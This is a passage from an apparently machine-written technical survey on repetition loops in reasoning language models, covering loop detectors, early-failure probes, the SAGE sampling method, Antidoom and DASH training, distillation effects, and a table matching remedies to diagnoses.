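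The detector gave early warning of 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition, and raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal runs. These figures come from eight models running LoopBench problems with greedy decoding. Without the requirement of several sentences in a row, the detector caught 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal runs. The test sets could be as small as 50 looping and 50 normal runs per model. At that size, a detection rate of 76% has a 95% interval of about 63% to 86%.

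False alarms would probably be more common in longer traces. Since r is the average score of normal text, normal sentences raise the total about as often as they lower it. The total therefore wanders, and is more likely to cross H by chance in a longer trace. Setting r between the averages for normal and looping text would pull the total back towards zero in normal runs, but would delay alarms.

### Cutting the loop and restarting

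Word Salad Chopper intervenes after repetition begins. It splits the trace at blank lines, and at each one a small classifier uses the network's activity to label the preceding passage as repetitive or not. After two repetitive passages in a row, the program deletes the text from that point, adds a prompt telling the model to finish, and gives it a fixed number of further tokens.

To label the classifier's training data, Xie and colleagues used a separate model that measures how similar two passages are in meaning. They labelled a passage as repetitive if it was nearly identical to an earlier one, and labelled everything after the first run of repetitive passages in each trace as repetitive too. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier distinguished repetitive from non-repetitive passages with 78% to 94% accuracy, depending on the benchmark and temperature. The result shows only that the network's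 activity differs inside a loop, although the researchers call the model "self-aware" of its loops. The model does not seem to use that difference to stop.

The program's usefulness depends heavily on temperature. On AIME 2025, 82% of the passages after the cutting point were repetitive at temperature 0, but only 14% were at 0.6. At 0.6, the program would therefore delete mostly new text, some of which leads to right answers. Cutting without a restart at that temperature lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 29.2%. With the restart, the program used 20% fewer tokens, and accuracy was 37.9% in one of the paper's tables and 36.3% in another.

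The researchers acknowledge that some runs fall back into a loop after the restart. This is unsurprising because the restarted model still reads everything that led up to the loop. Starting over from the question avoids this problem but discards any useful progress.

### Predicting failure from the first 150 tokens

Recognising almost immediately that a run will fail would save the most tokens. Oladri and colleagues tried this with their AIME runs on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They recorded the activity in all 28 layers at token 150 and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each layer to predict whether the run would end within 10,000 tokens.

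The probes were evaluated by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen doomed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen run that ends. For example, if two doomed runs score 0.7 and 0.4, and three runs that end score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the doomed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

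The probe on the best layer reached an AUC of 0.608. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with this AUC that flags half of the runs that never end also flags 35% of the runs that do. In this set, 76 runs did not end and 124 did, so stopping every flagged run would abort 38 runs that would never have ended and 43 that would have.

Even 0.608 is probably too high. It is the best AUC from 28 layers, and the researchers replaced any AUC below 0.5 with its mirror image, so that 0.45 became 0.55. This flipping raises the average score of a probe with no information above 0.5. Each AUC was calculated from five groups of about 40 runs each. An uninformative probe would average about 0.58 if the researchers flipped each group's AUC separately, or about 0.53 if they flipped only the overall average.

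A comparison probe used only visible features, such as repeated word pairs and the uncertainty of each token choice. Across nine positions in the first 300 tokens, it scored 0.035 lower on average, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.063). Oladri and colleagues agree that the probe is too weak to deploy. They need a larger sample to support their stronger claim, that the network encodes whether a run will end and does so "well before" this becomes visible.

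### Tokens saved and right answers lost

A detector's value depends on how often the model loops. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 runs with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Looping runs always reach the limit and never give a right answer. The other runs average 8,000 tokens, and 80% of them give the right answer. The tester uses the CUSUM detector, whose published rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are 74% detection and 24% false alarms, and stops a run at the first alarm. Assume the alarm comes after 8,000 tokens in a looping run and after 4,000 in a normal one.

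| Share of runs that loop | Looping runs stopped | Normal runs stopped | Tokens saved | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 of 20 | 235 of 980 | 15% | 188 of 784 |
| 10% | 74 of 100 | 216 of 900 | 25% | 173 of 720 |
| 50% | 370 of 500 | 120 of 500 | 47% | 96 of 400 |

When 2% of runs loop, nearly all the alarms are false, and most of the saved tokens come from runs that were going well. Even when 50% loop, the tester loses a quarter of the right answers.

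Starting a fresh run after each alarm protects accuracy but uses up most of the savings. If a fresh run averages 8,000 tokens, doesn't loop and has the usual chance of being right, then in the 10% row, restarting the 74 detected loops saves about 1.18 million tokens, and restarting after the 216 false alarms wastes 0.86 million. The net saving is 3%.

Waiting until the loop is visible works better. In the same example, verbatim repetition starts about 1,660 tokens after the early alarm. If the repeated unit has 50 tokens, the 30-gram rule described earlier flags it 980 tokens after that. Stopping all 100 looping runs at that point saves 21% of the tokens and loses very few right answers. Stopping the loops that the CUSUM detector catches saves only 17%. An early alarm is therefore useful only if redirecting the model at that stage leads it to right answers it would otherwise miss, which detection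 rates don't measure.

### Stopping once the answer is there

A model can also waste tokens after it has solved the problem. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures this in correct responses with the Ratio of the First Correct Step. Each response is split into steps at its line breaks, and the ratio is the position of the first step containing the right answer divided by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. In one MATH-500 example, the model found the answer after 500 tokens and wrote 452 more. More than half of the correct responses from three models continued past the step where the answer first appeared.

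The measure needs the answer key, so it can't be used to decide when a model should stop on a new problem. It also counts every check as waste, including checks that would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

Their sampling method, SAGE, looks for traces that end sooner without using the answer key:

1. Keep m partial traces.
2. Sample 2m possible next steps for each.
3. Score each extended trace by the average log-probability of its tokens, Φ = (1/k) · Σ log p(yᵢ), where k is the number of tokens so far.
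4. Keep the m best and repeat.
5. Stop when a trace that ends its thinking appears among the candidates, and answer from it.

An earlier version worked token by token. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 92% of 100 MATH-500 problems using an average of 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens with ordinary sampling. Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop. A more cautious reading is that traces whose tokens the model assigns high probability tend to be short and correct, at least on problems it can usually solve.

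The lengths include only the trace that SAGE returns. With m = 2, it samples eight candidate steps at each stage and keeps two, so a response that is 25% shorter can take several times as much computation. The score could also favour loops, because tokens inside an established loop have probabilities close to 1 and therefore nearly the best possible average. Searching for high overall probability sent GPT-2 into its loop about a Mexican university.

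The method makes more sense as part of training, where the extra computation happens once. In SAGE-RL, two of the eight traces that the model writes for each training problem come from SAGE. The rest of the reinforcement learning, here a standard method called GRPO, stays the same:

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 51.9%, 11,305 tokens | 52.5%, 8,424 | 55.3%, 6,422 |
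| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

The drop in length is large and consistent, while accuracy hardly changes in two of the three rows. Adding SAGE lengthened training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 27.1 to 30.2 hours.

Other ways to stop a model sooner may also cut useful work. Budget forcing ends the thinking at a fixed point whether or not the model has an answer. Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in the experiments described earlier.

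### Training away the first token of a loop

Liquid AI, a company that develops small language models, trains its models to avoid the token that starts a loop. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes the method, Antidoom:

1. Have the model answer hard prompts at a low temperature, and collect responses in which a passage repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters.
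2. Find the first token of the first repeat. This is the rejected token.
3. Take up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that position. These are the chosen tokens.
4. Train the model to prefer the chosen tokens there, while holding the rest of its probabilities close to their old values.

The fourth step affects only one position per example. Using several chosen tokens spreads the probability out, so the training doesn't just replace one overused word with another. The company also limits how often common tokens such as "Wait" and "So" appear as rejected tokens, because suppressing them too strongly makes reasoning worse.

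After training, the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%. The rate for an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. For the Liquid AI model, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight processors, and training took one to two hours on one. Training for too long damaged the models and often created new loops. A first round can also expose loops that start with other tokens, so Liquid AI sometimes runs a second.

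Benchmark scores also rose, most at low temperatures. Liquid AI attributes the rise entirely to less looping, since the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. If so, many of the looping runs could have reached a right answer had they not looped. After training, both models did best close to temperature 0 and worse near 1. The advice to sample at a high temperature may therefore help mainly by reducing looping, at least for these two models.

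In the list of rejected tokens for LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" began 11.4% of the loops, while "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together began 8.2%. Most repeated passages in that model started with other tokens, even though words that announce a change of direction are conspicuous in looping traces.

Antidoom doesn't teach the model which next step is right. In the star-graph example, removing the jump back to the start would end the loop, but the model would still choose a wrong branch four times out of five. The method should help most where the model already gives a good step high probability but gives an easy restatement slightly more.

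### Rewarding the useful part of a trace

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every token of a trace shares the credit or blame for the final answer. GRPO has the model write a group of traces for each problem and gives each trace an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 traces are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO gives each right trace an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, then makes every token in a trace more or less likely in proportion to that advantage. If a wrong trace found the right answer and then abandoned it, GRPO makes the good reasoning less likely along with the bad.

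DASH, the training method in *Know When to Stop*, divides the trace at each stated answer. Lee and colleagues compare each answer with the key and give the text leading up to it its own credit. Suppose a trace on divisibility by 22 states 2,304, confirms it, and ends on 4,608. Leaving aside a small partial reward for having found the right answer, the credit is:

| Part of the trace | GRPO | DASH |
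|---|---|---|
| Up to the first 2,304 | −0.58 | slightly positive |
| From there to the second 2,304 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| From there to 4,608 | −0.58 | from −0.58 down to −1.73 |

The penalty grows as the model moves further from the right answer. Each additional confirmation of 2,304 would earn less than the last, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat itself for credit.

Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on 16,500 problems and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks. DASH combined with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO with less bias towards long answers, scored 59.45%. Dr. GRPO alone scored 58.13%, GRPO 56.95%, and the model before training 55.65%. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised accuracy by 3.1 points on AIME 2024 and 4.1 on MinervaMath, but lowered it by 2.8 on AIME 2025. Without MinervaMath, the average gain falls from 1.3 points to 0.4.

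Responses with DASH were about as long as with Dr. GRPO, but announced changes of approach appeared 41% less often. DASH needs problems with a checkable answer and traces that state answers along the way, so it can't assign credit within a trace that loops without stating an answer.

Rewarding short answers is simpler and riskier. When Lee and colleagues gave a bonus for the shortest correct traces, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 58.5%, below the original model's 60.5%. Another common approach gives no reward to answers that exceed a length limit, and lowers the limit in stages. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, this shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's AIME 2024 responses from 12,300 to 7,085 tokens, and accuracy fell from 25.1% to 23.7%. This reward teaches a model to finish, but on problems it can't solve, the model can only learn to stop sooner.

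A reward can also subtract points for repeated text. Liquid AI warns that this takes careful calibration and a lot of compute-intensive generation during training. A penalty based on repeated n-grams would have the same errors as an n-gram detector, and could discourage correct tables and long decimals.

### Fine-tuning that makes traces longer before it makes them better

Distillation can itself make a model stall, though perhaps only temporarily. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models, which have had no instruction training, on 20,480 mathematics traces written by Qwen3-32B. They tested the models repeatedly over eight passes through the data.

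Response length rose sharply at first and then gradually fell, while accuracy on many benchmarks dropped early and recovered later. The longest responses tended to come when accuracy was lowest, and they often kept exploring unproductive paths. This aimless exploration decreased as accuracy recovered. The likely reason for this pattern is that models copy length and the habit of trying again more easily than the judgement about when to stop.

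Repeating the data helped more than adding to it. With the same number of training steps, Qwen3-14B scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes over 2,500 traces, but 48.0% after one pass over 20,000. Overtraining, with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased, lowered accuracy and made responses longer again.

A developer whose newly distilled model rambles should therefore plot response length and accuracy during training before adding a repetition penalty. If length is still falling, more training may solve the problem. More training may not help small models, though. Given the same data, the weaker models gained little or got worse, and kept writing long responses. The researchers interpret this as copying the style of reasoning without its substance.

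### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| What the trace shows | What to try first | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop before any answer | The recommended temperature, then a count-based penalty or a fresh run; Antidoom if the weights are available | The model may still lack the next step |
| Verbatim loop after the answer | Stop the run and keep the answer | Nothing, if the answer is right |
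| Right answer found, then abandoned | Training with credit for each part of the trace | On a new problem, nobody knows which answer was right |
| Reworded arguments or oscillation | A fresh run, or a continuation from before the first wrong turn | Penalties and n-gram detectors rarely notice it |
| One wrong answer, confirmed repeatedly | A different method or a check against a small case | Stopping early only saves tokens |
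| Errors in long arithmetic | A calculator, if the test allows one | Bookkeeping errors |
| A sound but very long list of cases | A prompt that asks for a way to reduce the cases | A larger budget helps only if the list nearly fits |
| Long-winded traces after distillation | More training on the same data, or a stronger base model | A small model may never improve |

Several of these remedies can make a benchmark run look better without improving its answers. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ran on GPQA Diamond at temperature 0, for example, cutting the loops removed 57% of the tokens, and the score went from 32.8% to 31.8%. The model had room to continue after each cut, but what it wrote next was rarely better, so it usually just reached a wrong answer sooner.

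The tester can check whether a remedy does more than save computation by running the same problems several times with and without it, then counting the answers that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Average accuracy can hide large changes in both directions. For example, Qwen3-4B's drop of 14.2 points on MATH-500 under DRY combines 85 problems lost with about 14 gained. If almost no answers change from wrong to right, the remedy should be reported as a saving in computation. The tester can then use the saved tokens for fresh attempts, which might take a different path.
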